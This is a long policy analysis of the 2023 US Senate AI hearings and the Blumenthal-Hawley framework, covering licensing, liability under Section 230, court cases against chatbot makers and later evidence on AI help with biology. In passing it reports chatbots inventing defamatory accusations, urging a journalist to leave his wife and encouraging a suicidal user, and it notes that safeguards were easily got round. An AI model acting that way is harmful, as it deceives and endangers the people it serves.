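The defamation rule shows how severe this would have been. In his statement, Russell described ChatGPT falsely reporting that an American law professor had been found guilty of sexual harassment. Under his rule, ChatGPT, the most popular AI product in the world, would presumably have come off the market that summer. He expected developers to object that language models have no notion of truth, but told the senators, "This is no excuse."

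Russell also wanted licences for AI providers and a register of software systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. He did not think this need be burdensome, since some 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year even though each needs about ten permits. He supported a new agency because Congress could not amend a statute every time the technology changed. The European Union, for example, had already had to add a section on language models to its draft AI Act. He also wanted to require providers to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it if the system began to replicate.

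In the long run, Russell hoped for something stronger than licensing. Each program would come with a mathematical proof that it was safe, and the computer's hardware would run the program only after checking the proof. Malicious developers would find this hard to avoid, since building their own chip industry would cost tens of billions of dollars or more. Russell recommended this partly because it would avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". But nobody could yet prove that a language model was safe, and he called the switch "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

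### From elections to superhuman AI

Blumenthal spoke in his opening statement about AI escaping control and creating "pandemic-grade viruses", yet his first question was about the 2024 election. The rest of the first round also focused on present harms. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million, and about what Google might do with a persuasive chatbot in its search engine. Klobuchar asked about fake videos of candidates and scammers who imitate a granddaughter's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

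In the second round, Blumenthal turned to "superhuman AI" that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. He said he thought the witnesses all agreed that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but their views differed. Bengio answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Russell had written that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough by themselves to produce it. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous systems later, though perhaps not much later.

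It was mostly Blumenthal who moved the hearing towards catastrophic risk. Hawley raised national security by taking up Amodei's phrase about the supply chain. He asked whether to restrict Chinese components and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Amodei had been thinking more about American technology ending up in the wrong hands. Hawley then returned to present harms, citing a Wall Street Journal report that Kenyan workers had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT.

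Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal brought up open-weight models, which anyone can download. He and Hawley had already written to Meta about its LLaMA model. Amodei thought the models released so far carried limited risk, but said a company cannot cut off a dangerous user once the model is on their own computer. Bengio wanted careful evaluation before future releases. Russell thought developers might have to accept liability, as a company would if it sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and somebody made a bomb.

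Many of the July proposals reappeared in the framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September, including licensing, registration, testing before release, the reporting of serious incidents, export controls and Russell's right to know when one is dealing with a machine. The framework left out Russell's mandatory recall and shutdown duty, Bengio's defensive laboratories and any restriction on open-weight models. It also doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. Blumenthal had used the phrase "safety brakes" in July for a means of stopping a system that was out of control, but in the framework it covers telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting a human review it.

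### How the biological forecast has fared

Amodei's window of two to three years ended in July 2026. Evidence from his own company, Anthropic, was mixed in early 2025. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported small controlled studies in which the company's newest model gave novices some help in planning, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a TIME article, tests before the release had pointed to a raised biological risk. The safeguards are evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but they don't show what a novice could actually have done.

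The best evidence against the forecast is a laboratory study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with no instructor or written protocol. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so this was a reasonable test of Amodei's warning about AI without safeguards.

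Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but the gap could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

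Results look very different for biology problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

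One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing experiments. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and found another explanation. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 were more accurate, which makes the trial less reassuring about current AI, although novices may still be unable to carry out better advice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that inexperience offers much protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

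Other recent assessments are divided. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). In MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

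Amodei's prediction about novices was probably too early, at least for the models of mid-2025. He was right that the models would improve quickly, and the 2025 trial doesn't show what a novice could do with those of late 2026. The trial also doesn't cover trained scientists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from good advice. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that the company had blocked them voluntarily, and there were still no legal guardrails against such use.

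## What did the September 2023 framework propose?

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, as published by Senator Blumenthal's office, is about 500 words long and has five headings: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Blumenthal called these principles "a solid starting point" in his office's announcement. Days later, he told the September hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the framework to encourage comment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Inside Privacy reported that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year.

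In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed how the government could use its existing powers. It concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would "almost certainly require new legislation".

### Who would have to register?

Under its licensing heading, the framework would require companies to register with the oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. The first category reflects Altman's approach in May, and the second is closer to Montgomery's. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) found the same split among proposals for AI registers and cited the framework as an example that combined the two approaches.

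Inside Privacy's summary left out the second group, which might well have been the larger one. Few companies were building models like GPT-4 in 2023, but the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues. If medicine counts as a high-risk situation, the makers of those devices would presumably have had to deal with two regulators. The framework's only guidance on such overlaps is that the oversight body should "cooperate with other enforcers".

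A developer in this group would have to register because of how other people used its model. A company selling software that recognises objects in photographs might not know that a police force had adapted it to recognise faces.

The framework also mentioned only companies, whereas Bengio had wanted to license individuals too. At the September hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft imagined an academic whose small open-source model did only four things well but could help someone create a dangerous virus. The framework would probably not have required that academic to get a licence.

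### Conditions, audits and staff

To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four kinds of programme. The senators did not define them, but the terms usually mean:

- Risk management: working out what could go wrong and reducing the danger.
- Pre-deployment testing: checking a model before release.
- Data governance: controlling where training data comes from and how the company uses it.
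- Adverse incident reporting: notifying the regulator or others when a model causes harm.

As written, the testing condition only requires a developer to have a testing programme. The model does not have to pass the tests, although Altman and Amodei had both asked for such a requirement. Congress could easily have added one, and the senators may have assumed that it would. Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor who testified in September, told the subcommittee that companies used procedural checks such as audits and certifications to turn laws into "box-checking exercises".

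The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this covers applicants but not existing licence holders or companies that should have applied but didn't. If licences expired every year or two, holders would regularly become applicants again, but the senators did not specify how long a licence would last.

Blumenthal and Hawley also suggested "considering vesting concurrent enforcement authority" in state attorneys general, which would let states such as Connecticut or Missouri enforce the federal rules alongside the federal regulator. The wording is surprisingly tentative for two former state attorneys general. It is also unclear who would consider the change. Grammatically it is the oversight body, but Congress normally grants such powers itself.

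The body would also report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including effects on employment. Near the end of the September hearing, Blumenthal said the framework "very much focuses on treatment of workers", including more training for them. This reporting duty is the framework's only reference to employment, and the framework contains nothing about training.

Finally, the body's staff would have to follow "strong conflict of interest rules". The senators wanted to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door", the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates. The framework doesn't specify how long officials must wait before joining an AI company, or whether they could own shares in one. Strict rules would shrink the pool of candidates, and Guha and colleagues already doubted the government's ability to hire and keep technical experts.

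### Registration or licensing?

Because the framework refers to both registering and licensing, its readers disagreed about what a company would need permission to do. WIRED read it as a ban on unlicensed work, while Guha and colleagues thought a company would register while developing a model and need a licence only to deploy it. The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *Oversight of AI* (2023) that companies would have to register and "pursue a license", but did not say what they could do before they had one.

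American law uses the word "register" for quite different arrangements, so the word alone doesn't settle the question. Guha and colleagues give the example of people who agree to act for a foreign government. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days, which is mostly a matter of filing the right information. A vaccine maker, by contrast, needs a licence, so it sends the FDA its study results and draft labelling and waits for an extensive review. Pesticide makers also "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits before approving them, so the registration works like a licence.

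The difference between registration and licensing matters most when a regulator is short of staff. A backlog of licence applications holds up companies' products, whereas a backlog of registrations leaves the regulator knowing less than it should. A licensing agency can stop a dangerous model without first proving anything in court, but it can also delay a harmless one by not processing the application.

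A statute would have needed to state exactly what a company could not do without a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote a clearer prohibition two years later, in a bill that would ban companies from deploying an advanced model until it met set safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Licensing was still politically sensitive in June 2026, when a presidential executive order created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order explicitly ruled out any interpretation that would authorise mandatory licensing.

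### The other four headings

The legal accountability proposal would let the oversight body and injured people sue AI companies, and would have Congress clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. The senators also wanted Congress to ban some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference. Congress could have passed these bans without creating a licensing system.

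The framework's national security section calls for export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced AI models, hardware and related technology from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights. Blumenthal noted in September that the Biden administration had already used existing law in October 2022 to block sales of some powerful chips to China.

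The framework refers only to the "transfer" of technology, which may leave a gap. A foreign company can rent American computers over the internet without importing a chip. Blumenthal raised this problem at the hearing, saying that cloud providers must not become a way around the controls. The heading mentions international competition, but the text beneath it contains only restrictions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in its response that the country could also "run faster", for example by training more scientists and admitting more skilled immigrants.

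The transparency heading is the most detailed after licensing. Developers would have to give users and business customers "essential information" about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate its performance. Guha and colleagues point out that much of what people know about large models comes from outside research, so this access could be valuable.

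People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. Companies would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. Allowing other means was sensible, since Guha and colleagues report that experts dispute whether watermarks are reliable, particularly in text. The oversight body would also run a public database of models and serious incidents.

Under the last heading, consumers would control how AI systems used their personal data, and companies using AI in "high-risk or consequential situations" would have to provide the "safety brakes" of notice and human review. The senators worded this requirement so loosely that, read literally, it gives the right to human review to the companies.

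The framework calls for "strict limits" on generative AI for children but doesn't suggest any. At the September hearing, Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Hawley said was 13. Smith would not commit to this and said an eighth grader might use the chatbot to learn algebra.

### Following one model through the system

The framework would have required a company developing a model as capable as GPT-4 to register, because the senators gave GPT-4 as an example, but they did not specify when. "Companies developing" such models could include a company that had only ordered the chips, or it could cover only companies that had started training.

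The company would also have to guess what to file, since the framework requires only "information about AI models". According to Guha and colleagues, most proposals for AI registers would require a model's architecture, size, training process and training data. The company could describe its plans for all of these before training, but it couldn't yet report how accurate or safe the model was.

The company could probably start training straight away because the framework does not expressly forbid it, although WIRED read the framework as requiring a licence first. When the company applied, it would have to show that it had the four programmes. The oversight body could audit the company but would not have to, and it would have no deadline for its decision.

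Months later the company tests the finished model. It chooses the tests itself, because the framework doesn't list dangers to look for or require outside testing before release. Suppose it finds that the model can give a novice useful help with making a pathogen, as Amodei had feared in July. The company has still met the testing condition. It might have to give the result to the oversight body as information about the model, but no rule requires the body to refuse a licence. The company might also have to tell its users, because the duty to disclose safety information has no exception for details that could help an attacker.

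The framework is clearer about the company's duties once it has its licence and releases the model. It must tell people that they are talking to an AI system, mark deepfakes and explain the model's limitations to business customers. If a bank uses the model to turn down loan applicants, the bank must notify them and presumably let them ask for a human review.

The company then updates the model. Guha and colleagues consider updates particularly important for licensing because they can change a model's behaviour and risks. A regulator has to decide which changes are big enough to require a new licence. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices include some future changes in the original approval. This is easier for a device with one medical purpose than for a chatbot with thousands of uses. The framework has no rule on updates, so the company could presumably keep changing its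 model under the same licence.

Finally, suppose the updated model recommends a wrong dose at a hospital and a patient is injured. The company must have an incident reporting programme, and the oversight body's database must include "significant adverse incidents". But the senators did not define a significant incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and it is unclear whether the hospital would also have to report the injury. The FDA's rules on medical devices are more concrete, and according to Guha and colleagues, they require manufacturers and importers to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Registration would at least help the regulator tell whether two reports concerned the same model.

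*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in setting up a reporting system, including who submits and receives reports, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. The framework specifies little beyond the developer's duty to have a reporting programme and the public's access to information about serious incidents. Separately, CSET proposed a standard template for mandatory incident reports and a way for ordinary citizens to submit their own, which would let the injured patient tell the regulator directly.

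After the injury, the oversight body could take enforcement action and the patient could sue. The company might also lose its licence, but only if Congress added a power to revoke it.

### What a statute would have needed

Better drafting could have closed some of these gaps, but others depended on unanswered questions. CSET argued that before licensing AI companies, policymakers needed to define the "key elements of AI safety, responsibility, and harm" that companies should address before release. CSET was open to licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

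In the example, a definition of safety would help the regulator decide whether the pathogen result was grounds for refusing a licence. A definition of responsibility would divide the duties between the developer and the hospital, and a definition of harm would establish whether the wrong dose was a reportable incident. CSET suggested starting with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of cases in which AI has caused harm. The database would be a good guide to problems like the wrong dose, but a poor one to the catastrophes that witnesses described in July, because they have not happened yet.

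Guha and colleagues think it is exceptionally hard to write safety standards for a model without knowing how people will use it. Car crash tests work because engineers can copy the kinds of crashes that happen on real roads. Developers train a model like GPT-4 without any single task in mind, so a regulator can't foresee or test for all its uses. This makes it much harder to write grounds for refusing a license than it would be for a medical device.

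The framework also lacks a threshold. "Sophisticated" is a matter of opinion, and GPT-4 is an example rather than a measurement. Guha and colleagues list proposals based on a model's size, the compute used to train it, its dangerous capabilities or its test scores. One would cover models that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each approach has weaknesses:

- Limits on size or compute go out of date, as Altman had told Ossoff in May.
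- A developer can alter a model slightly so that it fails a test but keeps its abilities.
- A model below a capability threshold can cross it after release, when someone gives it extra training or connects it to other software.

Companies design products to fall below regulatory thresholds. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones that the limit didn't cover. A low threshold would be harder to avoid but could overwhelm the regulator with paperwork. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted more than 120,000 of them when Guha and colleagues were writing.

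Specialists were still working out how regulations should define "frontier AI". *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by Toner and Fist, describes a series of summer workshops on the question. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors, so even this early work drew on the expertise of companies that would need licences.

Open-weight models are another serious omission, especially since Blumenthal had asked about them in July. Revoking a licence would achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded a model. Any of them could also modify it, and a regulator would then have to decide who counted as the developer. The export controls add to the problem because a company that lets anyone download its model also makes it available in China and Russia. A strict limit on transferring advanced models could therefore amount to a ban on publishing them.

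Congress would also have had to settle some more familiar questions about how the regulator would work:

- Deadlines: The senators set no date for the oversight body to open and no time limit for its decisions. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, setting up an agency with clear criteria and testing standards would take months, if not years. Reviews can be slow too. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA's median review time for drug applications was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it was down to 10.1 months for standard applications, perhaps partly because the agency was relying on less evidence.
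- Penalties: The framework specifies no fines or criminal offences. Even clear penalties need an agency willing to use them. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of clinical trials had broken federal reporting rules. Late reports could cost thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.
- Pre-emption: This is the displacement of state law by federal law. IBM had asked for it in June, but the framework leaves open whether a company with a federal licence would still have to obey state AI laws. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules would not answer that question.
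- Budget: Blumenthal repeated his May call for "sufficient resources" in September, but the framework contains no funding for the oversight body. Congress could have charged companies a fee to register, as many existing schemes do, or paid for the body from general taxation.

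## How would the framework have made AI companies liable for harm?

Lindsey Graham asked at the May hearing whether somebody harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he started with an example from social media. A mother calls a company three times because people are using its app to bully her child. The company promised in its terms of use to prevent bullying, but nobody answers her, and the child kills herself. Graham said the family can't sue because of Section 230. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that "we don't want to do that again", and none of them disagreed.

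Altman was less definite about his own company. When Graham asked whether OpenAI claimed Section 230 protection, he replied, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Graham then asked whether he could sue OpenAI under existing law if its tool harmed him, and Altman said that was beyond his legal expertise. Pressed again, he said that companies should have clear responsibility and that he didn't think OpenAI was claiming Section 230 protection. His answer helped the senators politically, but it probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's lawyers from raising Section 230 in a later case.

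Richard Durbin had already asked Altman what Congress should learn from Section 230. Altman said that companies like his bore a lot of responsibility for their tools, but so did users and the businesses that build products on top of a model. He called how to divide that responsibility "a super important question" and offered to help work it out.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley argued that Congress should let people harmed by generative AI sue the companies, including in class actions, where one case covers many people. He said companies usually captured the agencies that regulated them. He mentioned medical and election misinformation as possible grounds for lawsuits. Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley answered that Section 230 didn't protect OpenAI, but he didn't think any federal law guaranteed victims of generative AI access to the courts.

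Marcus thought the plan would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" and would often work too slowly, because litigation can take a decade or more. When Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress, Marcus said, "Yes, I do, in some ways." Hawley's better argument was that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict, and he asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

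Montgomery had told Graham that IBM wanted companies' liability to depend on whether they had taken reasonable care. Blumenthal suggested that this fitted Hawley's idea, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." But her written answers in June favoured enforcement by agencies instead of private lawsuits.

### Who provides a chatbot's answer?

Marcus also told Hawley that nobody yet knew whether Section 230 covered generative AI. The law prevents courts from treating an online service, or one of its users, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The service loses this protection if it helped create or develop the information. Many courts therefore ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to what made the content unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

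Section 230 can protect one part of a website and not another. Roommates.com gave people an open text box to describe the roommate they wanted, and a federal appeals court held that the law protected the company even if some of them wrote something discriminatory. But the company had also designed search and email systems that limited listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether someone had children. The court held that these systems contributed materially to the alleged discrimination, so Section 230 did not cover them.

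A chatbot company's software composes the answers, although users supply the questions and other people wrote most of the training data. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem in February 2023, during oral argument at the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, and that this "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that he suggested Section 230 would not protect such material. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

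The argument for protection is strongest when a chatbot works much like a search engine. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the chatbot accurately repeats a false accusation from it, the accusation came from the page's author. Courts have protected Google in similar circumstances, including when its software shortened and reformatted text so that a search result seemed to connect a man with a child indecency case. Two federal trial courts have also protected search engines that automatically suggested damaging words to go with a person's name. Comparing those suggestions to a chatbot's output is fairly natural, because a language model also predicts likely words.

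The legal scholar Jess Miers took this argument further in March 2023, saying that ChatGPT produced nothing until a user prompted it and that third parties' input drove everything it wrote. This reasoning seems too broad, because it would also excuse human speakers. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words people have encountered before, and people can still be liable for defamation. Miers's argument is weakest when a chatbot invents an accusation that appears nowhere in its training data, because then no other person provided it.

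The Congressional Research Service expected the answer to vary between products, and even between claims about the same product. A chatbot that retrieves text would have a better chance of protection than one that writes something new. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts could treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators". By then Miers expected that AI would eventually need a new kind of immunity. She thought it was hard to justify holding a company liable when a user had deliberately bypassed its reasonable safeguards.

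### The June 2023 bill

Hawley had told Marcus that it would be "easy" for Congress to settle the question, and on 14 June 2023 he and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. In a statement from Hawley's office, Blumenthal called it "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI". The bill, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (US Senate, 2023), is very short and makes two changes to the law.

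The first change would stop Section 230 from limiting federal or state civil claims and criminal charges against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". Services would keep Section 230's protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. The second change would define generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

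The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new right to sue, so a victim would still have needed a claim under some other law, such as defamation or negligence. Hawley's office nevertheless said it would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue". The bill would have done much less than the federal right of action Hawley had described in May.

In another way it was extremely broad. In a letter of objection that the R Street Institute (2023) published on 11 December, ten organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, pointed out that the definition covered autocomplete and possibly spelling and grammar checkers. Because a claim only had to "involve" generative AI, a service could lose its protection even when its AI had nothing to do with what made the content unlawful.

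The signatories gave the example of a musician who writes a libellous lyric and uses a platform's AI tool to produce synthetic vocals. The platform could be sued for the lyric even though the musician wrote it. It might lose its protection even if the musician never used the synthetic voice, because the tool could have generated one. The signatories also found a loophole. Because the bill removed protection only from services, a malicious user who manipulated ChatGPT into defaming someone might be able to repost the result without liability while OpenAI faced a lawsuit.

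Another concern was that the bill could have exposed content moderation to more litigation, since many platforms use AI to find posts that break their rules. Companies could still have relied on the good-faith clause, but whether a company acted in good faith is a question of fact, which makes it hard to get a case dismissed early. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California later held that a platform did not lose its Section 230 protection by moderating with AI, but the bill might have led to the opposite result.

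The letter overstated some of this. Losing Section 230 doesn't make a company liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove the claim. A judge might also decide that a spelling suggestion wasn't part of the conduct that led to a defamation suit. But the company might have to pay lawyers for months to get that decision, and sparing services this expense is one of the main purposes of Section 230. Hawley and Blumenthal could have answered much of the objection by limiting the bill to unlawful material that a company's own AI had helped to create.

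### Cruz's objection

On 13 December 2023, two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a request any one senator could block. The exchange appears in the Congressional Record under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), the title of the defence bill the Senate was debating that day. Hawley cited Microsoft's Sydney, which had told a journalist to leave his wife, and another chatbot, which had asked a user why he hadn't killed himself sooner. The user later killed himself. Hawley said parents should be able to sue technology companies just as they could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder.

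He also said that the big technology companies were the only ones in America that customers couldn't take to court. In May he had told Altman that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI. He tried to reconcile the two positions by saying that the companies had all testified that it did not cover them, and that his bill would put this "to the test".

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected that the committee was responsible for the bill but had not debated it, heard testimony about it or held a markup. He contrasted it with a 2017 bill that had narrowed Section 230 for websites profiting from sex trafficking. That bill had gone through committee and gained 70 Senate cosponsors, and only two senators had voted against it.

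Cruz also opposed the substance. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over 14 times the investment in Chinese AI companies, and he wanted to preserve that lead. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but thought repealing large parts of it would make platforms remove more speech. He preferred to withdraw protection from companies that engaged in what he considered censorship.

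Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once recommended simply letting people take technology companies to court, and asked why AI was different. Cruz said he still liked the idea of using liability, but in a "focused and targeted way". He did not think it prudent to unleash trial lawyers "to sue the living daylights out of every technology company for AI".

Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, written by a longstanding defender of Section 230, questioned what legal claim the journalist in Hawley's speech could have brought against Microsoft, a point Cruz had missed. It isn't illegal for a chatbot to profess love to someone, and removing a company's defence doesn't help a person who has no claim against it. Techdirt had also heard beforehand that no Democrat was interested in objecting, but that doesn't mean they all supported the bill, because nobody else needed to object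 once Cruz had. The bill never left the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Suing afterwards or licensing beforehand

The framework went further than the June bill. It asked Congress to make companies liable when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that a court would recognise. The oversight body could enforce this, and so could victims, through a private right of action, which is a statutory right to sue without waiting for the government. That right would have helped with the gap Techdirt identified, depending on which harms Congress listed.

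The framework did not specify what a victim would have to prove. Under IBM's reasonable care standard, an injured person would have to show that the company had been careless. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some defective products, proving the defect and the injury would be enough. The framework also did not divide responsibility between the developer, the business using the model and the user, although Durbin's exchange with Altman had suggested that a law would need to. Senators returned to these questions in liability bills of 2025 and 2026.

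Licensing and lawsuits suit different harms. A regulator deciding on a licence has to predict harm, while a court can examine harm that has already happened. Courts can also deal with small developers who would never need a licence. But someone has to be hurt before a court can act, and that person has to find a lawyer. At a later hearing, quoted in his office's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*, Senator Josh Hawley described the position of someone whose reputation a fake image had ruined, and conceded that "most people don't have money for" a lawsuit. Class actions can spread the cost when a product has harmed many people in the same way, but they are less useful to one person with an unusual injury.

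Licensing handles false statements about individual businesses badly. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for defamation over what Google's AI had told people about it. No regulator could check in advance everything a model might write about every company in the country, and a model could pass demanding safety tests and still make a false statement about one of them. A court can examine the actual words and the business the company lost, though this may take a while. A federal court sent the suit, filed under the company's legal name, LTL LED, back to state court in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

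Lawsuits are poorly suited to what Marcus called "wholesale misinformation". He imagined a foreign actor using AI to make billions of false items, perhaps to influence an election. A voter who believed one of them would struggle to identify its author or prove a financial loss, and a court might not rule until the winner had served a full term. A licensing agency could at least require the developer to test and monitor for this kind of misuse, although it would have little control over a model developed abroad.

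Combining licensing with lawsuits, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, could make each work better. Test results and incident reports filed with the regulator might help a victim prove what a company knew. But a company might argue that its licence showed it had taken reasonable care. The framework didn't say whether a licence would count as a defence, which would have made a large difference to the lawsuits Hawley favoured.

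### Chatbots in court

Courts began to hear these disputes before Congress had acted. In June 2023 a radio host, Mark Walters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had defamed him. Another man sued Microsoft because an AI summary in its Bing search engine had combined facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. The Congressional Research Service found that neither company had raised Section 230 by late December.

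OpenAI won the Walters defamation case in May 2025 without relying on Section 230 immunity. A Georgia court ruled that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken its output as fact. It also found that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed the company was neither negligent nor malicious, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). The June 2023 bill to remove Section 230 immunity would have made no difference to Walters, because the court heard his case and he lost under ordinary defamation law. A new federal right of action might have helped him, but only if Congress had set a lower standard of fault.

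*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went better for the plaintiff. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, after her teenage son killed himself. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed one claim but let the others proceed. She found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of care because the risks of such humanlike systems were foreseeable. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but she held that it was too early to decide that question, as Social Media Victims Law Center's *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case* reports.

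An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 as a defence, and took this as a sign that companies doubted it would work for chatbots. Quinn Emanuel offers another explanation, that plaintiffs now accuse companies of designing unsafe products rather than publishing harmful words, so Section 230 may never come up. Both could be true. Either way, the immunity that Hawley wanted to abolish had not been the main obstacle in these cases.

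The First Amendment could turn out to be a bigger obstacle, and Congress can't remove it by amending a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that the First Amendment might still block some claims if Section 230 were repealed, though it probably protects less than Section 230 does. The issue has already come up in a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

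In March 2026, a judge considered Section 230 in two cases against Meta, which concerned advertising tools, not chatbots. In both, investors said they had lost money in share scams advertised on Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* alleged that Meta's generative AI had written some of the false advertising copy. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage, reasoning that even if scammers had inspired the wording, "that language is still the creation of Meta". The plaintiffs in *Suddeth*, decided the same day, alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 protected Meta.

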